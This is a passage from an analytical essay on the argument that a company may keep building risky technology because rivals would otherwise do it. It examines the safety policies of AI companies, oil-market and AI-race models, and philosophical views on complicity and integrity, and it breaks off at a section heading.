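A less noticed part of the policy may be more useful to outsiders because it requires Anthropic to explain its use of the argument. The requirement applies if Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly because rivals pose the risk anyway. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits would come from continuing, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust,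 a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. Tobacco and coal companies never had to publish this kind of explanation. Anthropic can redact the published report, though it says it will disclose each redaction.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it may relax its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This last promise is meant to keep the harm ratio above 1, but a company could keep it and still lower its standards greatly if the rival's standards were even lower.

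Google DeepMind was vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended its safeguards for the whole industry and said they would protect society only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. It said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar, but it listed no steps it would take before relaxing its safeguards.

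Each clause is reasonable alone, but together they could let standards fall without anyone deciding that they should. If one company relaxes its standards because of a careless newcomer, the next can cite both as reasons to relax its own. OpenAI's rule that it must keep its standards above the rival's slows this down, and Anthropic's second commitment could push standards up if every leading company became careful at once.

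### Amodei's two essays

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei described Anthropic's course as a middle way. Building AI too fast is reckless, he wrote, but not building it deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic committed to taking only one of his proposed measures on its own, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. The rest, including limits on speed, depended on agreements with other companies and governments. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting model training, and that companies would gain time without losing commercial advantage if they coordinated it.

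In the November essay, Amodei makes the replacement argument in its fullest form. He writes that when many actors can build powerful AI, the danger depends on how they build it. A careful company could publish safety methods for others to copy, attract people who prefer responsible employers, and help the public understand the risks. He argues that Anthropic could in this way make the total risk from AI lower than if the company had never existed.

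He also denies that the "race to the top" means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. But he admits a tension, because a company can lead by example more effectively when it is ahead, and being ahead also speeds up everyone else. He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

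Judging the claim about total risk requires weighing at least three effects: the risk from Anthropic's own models, the risk it adds by pushing rivals to move faster, and the risk it removes by improving their practices. Amodei gives examples of the third effect and acknowledges the second, but he doesn't estimate the size of either. His claim could be true, but a company that improved every rival's safeguards a little might still have raised the total risk if it also brought dangerous AI forward by a year.

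Comparing today's world with one in which Anthropic never existed also doesn't settle what the company should do now. Much of the benefit from its published research and its influence on rivals would remain if it slowed down or stopped. Conversely, even if founding it was a mistake, staying might still be right, because leaving would not undo the competition it set off.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That commitment is welcome, though Philip Morris executives made a similar one about cigarettes. Alongside the November essay, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

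Anthropic's prospectus, which describes its business and risks to investors, shows more of the commercial pressure. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as a statement that Anthropic will not pace development on its own. He also finds that the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In September, Amodei had written that companies should pursue this kind of self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

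### OpenAI's position in September 2026

A week before Amodei's first essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes. In his view, no company had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to Curi and colleagues, AI executives and researchers are increasingly convinced that they can't safely slow down alone, and are asking governments and rivals to restrain everyone.

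Pachocki's wording allowed for continuing at maximum speed a little longer, and OpenAI did not slow its announcements. It had released GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model, three days before he wrote, and two days afterwards it announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to Karpf, Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan, so by mid-September the leaders of three competing companies had all spoken well of slowing down together.

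Some of their employees drew a different conclusion. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic that week because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him publicly but stayed. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control and was not clearly on course to find one. Both men could be right, since a developer can be more careful than its rivals without being careful enough.

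Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, told Mills that companies keep having the same internal discussion: "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026). Mills also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions of dollars, which they could justify only by continuing to improve their models.

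### The version about China

When the replacement is an authoritarian foreign government, people who make the argument fear that it would use powerful AI to dominate other countries, even if its engineers were as careful as American ones. American law can't bind that government, which makes it easier to defend the premise that no common rule is available.

The Trump administration has put this version most bluntly. Curi and colleagues reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Donald Trump wrote the same month, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

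Companies have cited competition with China to argue for policies that have little to do with safety. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies lost the right to use copyrighted work, the race was effectively over. The argument served to spare OpenAI a cost, although copyright may well affect how fast American companies improve their models.

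The China version of the argument can't justify any one American company's decision to stay in the race. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would still be racing China, and the same is true for each of the others. At most, the argument counts against a pause by the whole country. Even then, a country that is ahead can slow down somewhat and use part of its lead to work on safety. Amodei relies on this when he says that the United States need not lose its lead through coordinated pacing. He also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, which would weaken China as a replacement and make a slower pace less risky.

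The American government has been less consistent. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. Supporters argued that such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They may be right, but the chips also help the competitor whose progress is supposed to make a pause impossible. In the same month as Bessent's remark, the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline is a much smaller commitment than a mutual pause, but it suggests that China was willing to agree to something. Bessent's claim about what China would do remains an untested prediction until someone offers China a pause that both sides could verify.

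### The companies' record on common rules

Most tobacco and fossil fuel companies failed the test of whether they welcomed rules that would also bind their rivals. The AI companies' record is mixed and varies a good deal between companies.

The first big test in the United States was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. If a model cost over $100 million to train, its developer would have had to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down, and could have been sued if the developer's failures led to a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that companies that moved away would still be covered if they did business in the state.

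Anthropic asked for large changes to the bill, including removing the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of them. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said that the company wasn't certain and did not formally endorse it. Musk said that California should probably pass the bill, although it would have applied to his own company, xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour. Newsom vetoed the bill.

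A narrower bill, SB 53, became law in California a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed. OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already followed federal or European arrangements, and welcomed the law after he signed it. Anthropic's support was useful but involved little sacrifice, since the company already did most of what the law requires. SB 1047 would have burdened the company more, and its support for that bill was weaker and came later.

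OpenAI's position on federal rules changed as its business grew. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models. Two years later, at a hearing where competition with China was a main theme, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI did, however, sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, as did Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

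In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. OpenAI had already asked the White House to relieve companies of the growing number of state laws. That request is defensible, because fifty sets of rules are harder to follow than one. But blocking state laws without a federal law to replace them would lift the limits on careless rivals too. Amodei opposed the ten-year ban in The New York Times and asked for a national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

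Political spending showed the same division. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife were among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a campaign group launched in 2025 to oppose candidates who favoured strict state regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. The donations were personal, so OpenAI can say they were not its own, but Brockman helps run the company. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that backs candidates who support AI safeguards. Curi and colleagues quote Bores on technology companies' "long history" of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

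Anthropic's support for regulation has also made critics suspicious. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of harming start-ups. (Regulatory capture means a company shapes the rules to suit itself.) Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its strictest duties, and that Anthropic would prefer a federal standard.

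Karpf makes a similar accusation, but he wants more regulation. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also doubts that outside evaluators can stay independent inside a company that might later hire them at much higher salaries. He notes that bank supervisors have power because the law puts them inside banks. Amodei partly agrees. He had asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he proposed a law that would include them.

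A rule that benefits Anthropic can also restrain careless rivals, so the benefit alone does not make the rule bad or Anthropic's support for it insincere. That support would be more convincing if the rule required the company to give up something important. Amodei's November outline includes such a rule, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, this limit would restrict the plan Anthropic expects its business to depend on.

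## Models of replacement in a market and in a race

Economists have worked out the replacement argument most fully for goods like oil, which many producers sell on a world market. When a small producer stops, the price rises until other producers' extra output and buyers' lower consumption together cover the shortfall.

### The replacement rate in a market

Two numbers determine the replacement rate. The price elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage by which other producers raise their output when the price rises by 1%. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which consumption changes, and d is its size without the minus sign. If the price rises by p percent, other producers add s × p percent of world output and buyers give up d × p percent. Together the two must cover all the missing oil, so the part that other producers make up is

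r = s / (s + d)

Suppose that s is 0.6, d is 0.3, the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day, and a producer of 900,000 barrels a day shuts down. The price rises by 1%, other producers add 600,000 barrels a day, and consumption falls by 300,000. The replacement rate is 0.67, so for every 100 barrels withdrawn, other producers supply 67 and the world uses 33 fewer.

r depends only on the ratio of s to d. In street drug dealing, new sellers enter at the going price, so s is very large and r is close to 1. r is also close to 1 if buyers will pay almost any price. If rivals have no spare capacity and can't build any, s is near zero and most of the lost output isn't replaced. Banks and insurers that refuse to back new coal mines lower s for everyone who might fill a gap.

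Withdrawal raises total harm only if the replacement rate, r, multiplied by the harm ratio is more than 1. The harm ratio therefore has to exceed 1/r, which equals 1 + d/s. In the example this threshold is 1.5, so the replacement oil would have to do more than 1.5 times as much harm per barrel as the oil it replaces.

Replacement oil rarely comes close to causing 1.5 times the carbon emissions of the oil it replaces, because most of a barrel's emissions come from burning it, whoever pumped it. *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2014) puts the emissions from burning 1,000 tonnes of oil at about 3,070 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It assumes that extraction adds 90 tonnes in Norway and 300 tonnes for the other producers outside OPEC, the exporters' cartel. The totals are 3,160 and 3,370 tonnes, so replacing Norwegian oil with theirs gives a harm ratio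 of 1.07. Extraction from Canadian oil sands emits around three times the world average, but this raises the ratio only to about 1.12. To reach 1.5, the replacement's extraction would have to emit about 1,670 tonnes, more than half as much as burning the oil.

The result is different for harms that occur only where the oil is extracted, such as spills, bribery or deaths at work. Burning the oil adds nothing to these harms, so a careless operator could easily do more than 1.5 times the harm of a careful one. With the same replacement rate, an oil company could make a sound case for the strong version of the argument about spills but a poor one about the climate.

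### Published estimates for oil

Keystone XL was a planned pipeline that would have carried up to 830,000 barrels a day from Canada's oil sands towards American refineries. The State Department estimated that it could add up to 27 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets* (Erickson and Lazarus, 2014) applies the market model in reverse, since a pipeline adds oil instead of removing it. It calculates that each extra barrel from the oil sands would lower the world price enough to raise consumption by 0.6 barrels, which implies a replacement rate of 0.4. Its upper estimate of the added emissions was 110 million tonnes a year. According to RTCC's *Keystone climate impact ‘four times’ greater than US govt estimate*, the researchers said that the government had left out the effect on world markets.

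Their lower estimate was zero. In a reply to a critic, Lazarus and Erickson (2014) explained that the result depends on how much more oil companies would produce because of the pipeline. If the same oil would have reached buyers by rail, refusing the pipeline would not reduce emissions. The elasticity formula does not cover this case because it assumes the oil has already left the market.

For Norway, Fæhn and colleagues assumed long-run elasticities of 0.5 for both demand and non-OPEC supply. The simple formula would give a replacement rate of 0.5. Their rate is 0.55, because they treat OPEC as a large producer that adjusts its output to maximize its income. Buyers who switch from oil to coal and gas offset another 9% of the saving, and differences in extraction take away about 1%. For each tonne of carbon dioxide that Norway keeps in the ground, world emissions fall by 0.35 tonnes. The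 results under other assumptions vary widely:

| Assumption | Fall in world emissions per tonne withheld |
|---|---|
| OPEC maximizes its income (main case) | 0.35 |
| OPEC behaves like any other competitor | 0.38 |
| OPEC keeps its output fixed | 0.49 |
| Demand is twice as elastic as supply | 0.53 |
| Supply is twice as elastic as demand | 0.20 |
| OPEC keeps the oil price fixed | 0.005 |

In the last case, OPEC holds the price steady by pumping another barrel for each one that Norway withholds, so the weak version is practically true. Economists disagree about how OPEC behaves, so an oil company could reasonably say that replacement might be nearly complete. But emissions do not rise in any of the six cases, even though the replacement oil takes more energy to extract. The strong version, which Norwegian politicians and oil companies use, therefore fails even on the assumption most favourable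 to them.

The elasticities are uncertain. The studies that Fæhn and colleagues reviewed put the long-run demand elasticity for oil or petrol anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.84. With the International Energy Agency's demand figure of 0.15, and supply still at 0.5, the replacement rate would be 0.77 and the harm ratio would need to exceed 1.3. The study with the lowest demand figure also put supply at about 0.01, which brings the rate back to a half. A low demand elasticity therefore supports a claim of full replacement only if supply is much more elastic.

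In the United States, drilling on adjacent land can replace oil and gas from federal land. Prest (2022), in *Supply-Side Reforms to Oil and Gas Production on Federal Lands*, modelled a ban on new federal leases. He found that, after allowing for replacement, the ban would cut emissions about a quarter as much as the government had originally expected from the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's rule for power stations, and would cost the government $5 billion a year in royalties. In testimony to Congress, Prest (2021) said that state and private land and other countries would make up part of the lost production. The decline would take more than a decade, because companies could keep drilling under their existing leases. Resources for the Future's *How Would More Federal Oil and Gas Leasing Increase Global Emissions?* (2024) reports Prest's estimate that a large expansion of leasing would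 add 1.2 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases through 2050.

In all these models, other producers and buyers respond only to price, which leaves out ways of limiting replacement. Fæhn and colleagues show that if a country cuts its consumption as much as its production, the world price stays the same and nobody has a reason to pump more. They also cite the economist Bård Harstad's proposal that countries wanting to cut supply buy the foreign deposits most likely to replace theirs and leave them unused. A binding cap on every producer would go further by reducing s to zero.

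### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

The market model could describe an AI company's customers switching to its rivals, but what the companies say they fear is a careless developer reaching very powerful AI first. In a race, a competitor's exit can change how carefully the others work as well as how much they produce. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model of such a race:

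1. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety.
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.
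5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. The team values its own win more than a rival's by e times the safety level. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases lowering safety adds x to its risk. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of µ/(e × n). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

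When µ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. The risk rises to 67% with three teams and 80% with five. If two teams are half as hostile to each other, they choose complete safety.

In this version of the race, a team that leaves makes the world safer. When three teams become two, the risk falls from 67% to 50%. Each remaining team is more likely to win anyway, so it has more to lose from cutting corners. This counts against the replacement argument, but the model cannot test the strong version, in which the team that leaves is more careful than those that stay, because all the teams in the model have the same attitude to risk.

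More information makes this race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values, the risk rises from 50% to 67% whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. When everything is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a team far ahead is more careful than one just ahead. Adding teams can reduce the risk, but only if each knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and they seldom win against a large field.

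In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that information about rivals has two opposing effects. Countries that learn they are far apart can relax, while countries that learn they are close race harder. When a small lead has less effect on who wins, the first effect is stronger and openness helps.

### When rivals can respond to restraint

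The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety levels once, so none can respond when another holds back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modelled two firms that each develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. Further development raises the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low compared with the profit from continuing, each firm continues whatever the other does, as the replacement argument assumes. If the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. When each can immediately see that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will follow.

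This result depends on fast detection and trust. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, the two can get stuck in an endless race. If each strongly suspects that the other would never stop, they always race until disaster. Faster detection can even make things worse for a while, because it tempts each firm to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when risk is low, and only a careful pace can last when risk is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Keeping new models secret until release makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Openness helps in this model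 but hurts in *Racing to the Precipice*, because the firms here can respond to what they see by slowing down.

According to these models, when the risk is high, a firm might well stop if its rival did. That weakens the case for carrying on made by AI leaders who describe the risk as high. But the firms in both models agree about how large the risk is. A rival that thinks the warnings are exaggerated would act as if the risk were low and keep going.

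*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. The potential loss is the same for every player, so it cancels out when each compares waiting with going ahead. This is the weak version of the argument in mathematical form. If someone will deploy the technology regardless, and it is equally dangerous whoever does, one company's restraint changes nothing. The loss no longer cancels out if a company's restraint lowers the total risk, as it can when rivals respond.

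### What one company's restraint achieves

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect the result to do more harm than good. Dziuda says they do this "because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

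The same model offers some support for careful developers. If one firm can convince the others that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect. In both cases, the others must believe that the careful developer won't speed up when it falls behind. A company that must also win customers and investors would find that hard to prove.

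Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated the effect of restraint by one company, using assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group. Three companies each devote half their computing power to making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one cuts its share almost to zero, its rivals reduce theirs to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule made all three cut their shares almost to zero, the risk would fall to 6%. One company's restraint thus achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would. This strongly supports adopting the rule, but it is not a reason for a company to avoid acting alone.

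Most of the drop from 75% to 57% follows from Gan's assumption that each company contributes a third of the total danger and that nobody takes over the share of a company that slows down. On that assumption, the risk would fall to about 61% even if the rivals changed nothing. Gan also assumes that all three companies put the same effort into safety, so the one that holds back is no more careful than the others. A defender of the replacement argument could fairly object that customers and researchers might move to a less careful rival.

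How rivals respond also depends on the value of winning. When one company slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize for leading is large compared with what each company keeps anyway, and speed up if the prize is small. To slow the race, a common rule has to limit speed itself. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster.

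### A worked example of a careful developer's entry

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show when a careful developer makes a race safer by joining it. Suppose a single developer is going to build very powerful AI, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A more careful developer, whose AI would carry a 10% risk, considers joining the race. It would have a 40% chance of finishing first, and only the winner's AI matters.

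If the rival behaves as before, the total risk falls to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20%, which is 16%. But competition may make the rival hurry. If its risk rises to 25%, the total is 19%, and if it rises to 30%, the total is 22%, which is higher than if the careful developer had stayed out. Entry reduces the total risk only if the rival's risk stays below about 26.7%.

In general, the rival's risk can rise by at most the difference between the two developers' original risks, multiplied by the careful developer's odds of winning. Here the difference is 10 points and the odds are 40 to 60, so the limit is 6.7 points. For a developer with only a 10% chance of winning, the limit is 1.1 points. If the race also raises the careful developer's own risk to 15%, the limit at the original odds falls to 3.3 points. This example assumes complete replacement and a rival that starts out twice as dangerous, yet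 the strong version can still fail because entry adds pressure.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competitive pressure affects people's choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a risk for the player who made it. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's behaviour contributed to unsafe choices, which attitudes to risk alone did not explain. The experiment can't show how much risk a real company would add. Unlike the risk in the experiment, an AI catastrophe would also harm people who had been careful.

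Leaving a race is a different decision from entering one. Suppose the careful developer did enter and its rival's risk rose to 30%, bringing the total risk to 22%. If the careful developer leaves and the rival returns to its earlier pace, the total risk falls to 20%. If the rival keeps hurrying, perhaps because investors now expect it to, the total rises to 30%. Leaving helps only if the rival's risk falls below 22%. Staying can therefore be right even if entering was a mistake, but the developer can't assume that the rival's risk would stay at 30% after it left.

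The example also leaves out what rivals learn from each other. An article in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge leaks and is quickly copied, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. In that case, a careful developer could bring dangerous AI closer even in the races it loses. Learning from rivals can also slow a race. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that firms may delay entering to learn from their rivals' experiments. In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish every advance slow to the pace of a common rule, because none of them can get ahead.

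Safety methods can spread in the same way. If the rival copied enough of them to cut its own risk from 20% to 15%, the total risk would be 13%. A binding rule that held both developers to the careful one's standard would lower it to 10%, whichever won.

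## Whether a true replacement claim would justify going ahead

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether the strong version of the replacement argument, if factually correct, would justify carrying on.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the research will go on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research more zealously.

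Under utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results, George should accept the job. Williams disagreed, and he objected even more to how obvious the theory makes the answer look. It treats people as equally responsible for what they do and what they fail to prevent, which leaves out the idea that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do". George's opposition to these weapons is one of the convictions he lives by. If he must set it aside whenever someone else's zeal means that refusing would lead to worse results, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, and he loses what Williams called his integrity.

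Williams thought integrity could sometimes be outweighed. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visitor, shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. A defender of a frontier AI company could say that when human survival is at stake, the company is more like Jim than George. But the company is relying on a forecast about its rivals, whereas Jim knows what the soldiers will do. Even a careful developer's AI might also cause the catastrophe the developer hoped to prevent, and Jim's shot carries no comparable risk of killing all twenty captives.

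People with different commitments can also reach different decisions when they act with integrity. A researcher whose deepest commitment is to making AI safe could refuse to leave a company for the same reason that George refuses to join the laboratory. Williams's argument explains why someone may turn down such work even if the replacement claim is true, but it doesn't show that everyone must turn it down.

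### Harm that nobody does alone

Another British philosopher, Jonathan Glover, examined the excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He compared it with the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover answered that if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it.

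Dividing the harm doesn't answer a bandit who says that someone else would take the beans anyway, because the villagers would then lose the same amount whatever he does. Glover mostly judged acts by their results, and he accepted that this excuse can sometimes be sound, but he argued that people who use it tend to leave out side effects. One person's refusal can encourage others to refuse, and taking part can change the character of the person who does it. He still rejected a strict rule of never taking part, because he thought it showed too much concern for one's own virtue.

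On Glover's view, the size of the side effects matters a great deal, and they are probably larger for a company than for George. Hardly anyone would notice a chemist turning down a job, but if a leading AI company stopped because it thought its product might kill everyone, governments, investors and its rivals' employees would hear about it.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit thought it a mistake to look only at the effects of each act separately. He argued that an act that makes no difference can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. On his account, the group that does the harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently.

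Parfit contrasted the gunmen with a case in which a poisoner gives a man a drink that will kill him painfully within minutes. A bystander can save another person, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly. The bystander does it only because the man is already dying. Parfit held that the bystander does nothing wrong and that the poisoner alone is to blame, since the man would have lived if the poisoner had acted differently.

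An AI company that would stop as soon as its rivals did is arguably like the bystander, while one that would carry on anyway is more like the second gunman. So how a company would act under a common rule is evidence of how much it is to blame, as well as of whether it is sincere. But even a sincere company has a weaker case than the bystander, because the poisoned man was certain to die, while the people the company puts at risk might otherwise have lived.

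### Complicity

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) addresses individuals inside a large organization. Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference each of them makes. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden by hundreds of bombers in 1945. Each crew meant to help burn the city, though it would have burned even if any single crew had been absent.

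Kutz's principle fits the engineers inside an AI company, who share a project, better than it fits the companies, which are competing with one another. If building the system is wrong, an engineer can't escape responsibility by pointing out that the company would have hired someone else. But the principle doesn't settle the disputed question of whether building it is wrong when a worse company would otherwise do so.

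Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree and hold that good results can outweigh it. One of their main cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Men who had organized the killing controlled the camps and took some of the aid. The French section of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other aid groups stayed to treat the refugees. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the groups that stayed could have contributed to a wrong and still made the right choice. An AI company could defend itself similarly, admitting that it adds to a dangerous race but arguing that the good it does outweighs this. It would then have a reason to keep its contribution to the race small and to keep looking for a way out.

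### MacAskill's defence of counting replaceability

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, defended this kind of reasoning in "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference" (2014). He argued that someone who takes a job at a charity usually displaces another applicant who would have done it almost as well, and so adds only the difference between their work and the other applicant's. But if someone becomes a banker and gives away half their salary, the person they displace would probably have given away much less, so most of the donation is a gain. If the bank does harm, the displaced person would have contributed to it in much the same way.

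The strongest form of the argument is based on the interests of the people at risk. If George refuses the job, he keeps his integrity, but the victims of the other chemist's weapons suffer as a result. They would surely want George to take the job. Similarly, if one AI developer really would create half as much risk as another, everyone exposed to that risk has a reason to want the more careful developer to do the work.

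People already accept this reasoning when they do good. In another of Parfit's cases, four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners. If one of them leaves to save ten other people, a fifth person will take that rescuer's place. Parfit thought it obvious that the rescuer should go and save the ten. Someone who counts the replacement in that case needs a reason to ignore it when the work is harmful.

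Williams's reason is that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. A more practical reason is that replacement is rarely complete. The market formula for oil also applies to workers. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career advice organization 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, pointed out in 2015 that when one more person is willing to do a job, hiring becomes slightly easier and cheaper, so employers hire slightly more people.

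MacAskill later became more cautious. In advice for 80,000 Hours, he and Todd wrote that taking a job that does serious direct harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even if the benefits seem to outweigh the harm. People often misjudge such benefits, and ordinary rules against doing harm protect against these errors. That caution applies more strongly to an AI company, because it would be estimating the benefits of its own survival.

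### If everyone reasons this way

The replacement argument can be true for every company that uses it and still lead them all to a bad result. Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) shows how with an example in which two people each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does.

If neither pushes, each can correctly say that pushing alone would have made things worse, so each has done the best it could given what the other did. Yet the outcome is 4 worse than if both had pushed. If pushing the button means giving up dangerous work, this is the strong version of the replacement argument, in which each company is right about the other and both continue.

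Regan's remedy is for people to find out who else is willing to cooperate, and then do the best they can together, given what those who won't cooperate will do. This requires them to look for partners before treating others' behaviour as fixed, but it doesn't require anyone to stop alone whatever the consequences.

Immanuel Kant's test of whether a person could want everyone to follow the same rule gives a similar result. If every company followed the rule "continue as long as the others do", they could all continue or all stop, depending on what each expected the others to do. A company that follows this rule should therefore say clearly, and in a way its rivals can check, that it would stop if they did. If it keeps announcing that its rivals will never stop, it gives them a reason to think that it won't either.

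This objection doesn't work if the rival would refuse to stop on any terms. The result worth 10 is then out of reach, and the choice is between 6 and 0. Several arguments about AI in the autumn of 2026 were about whether the companies had reached that point.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

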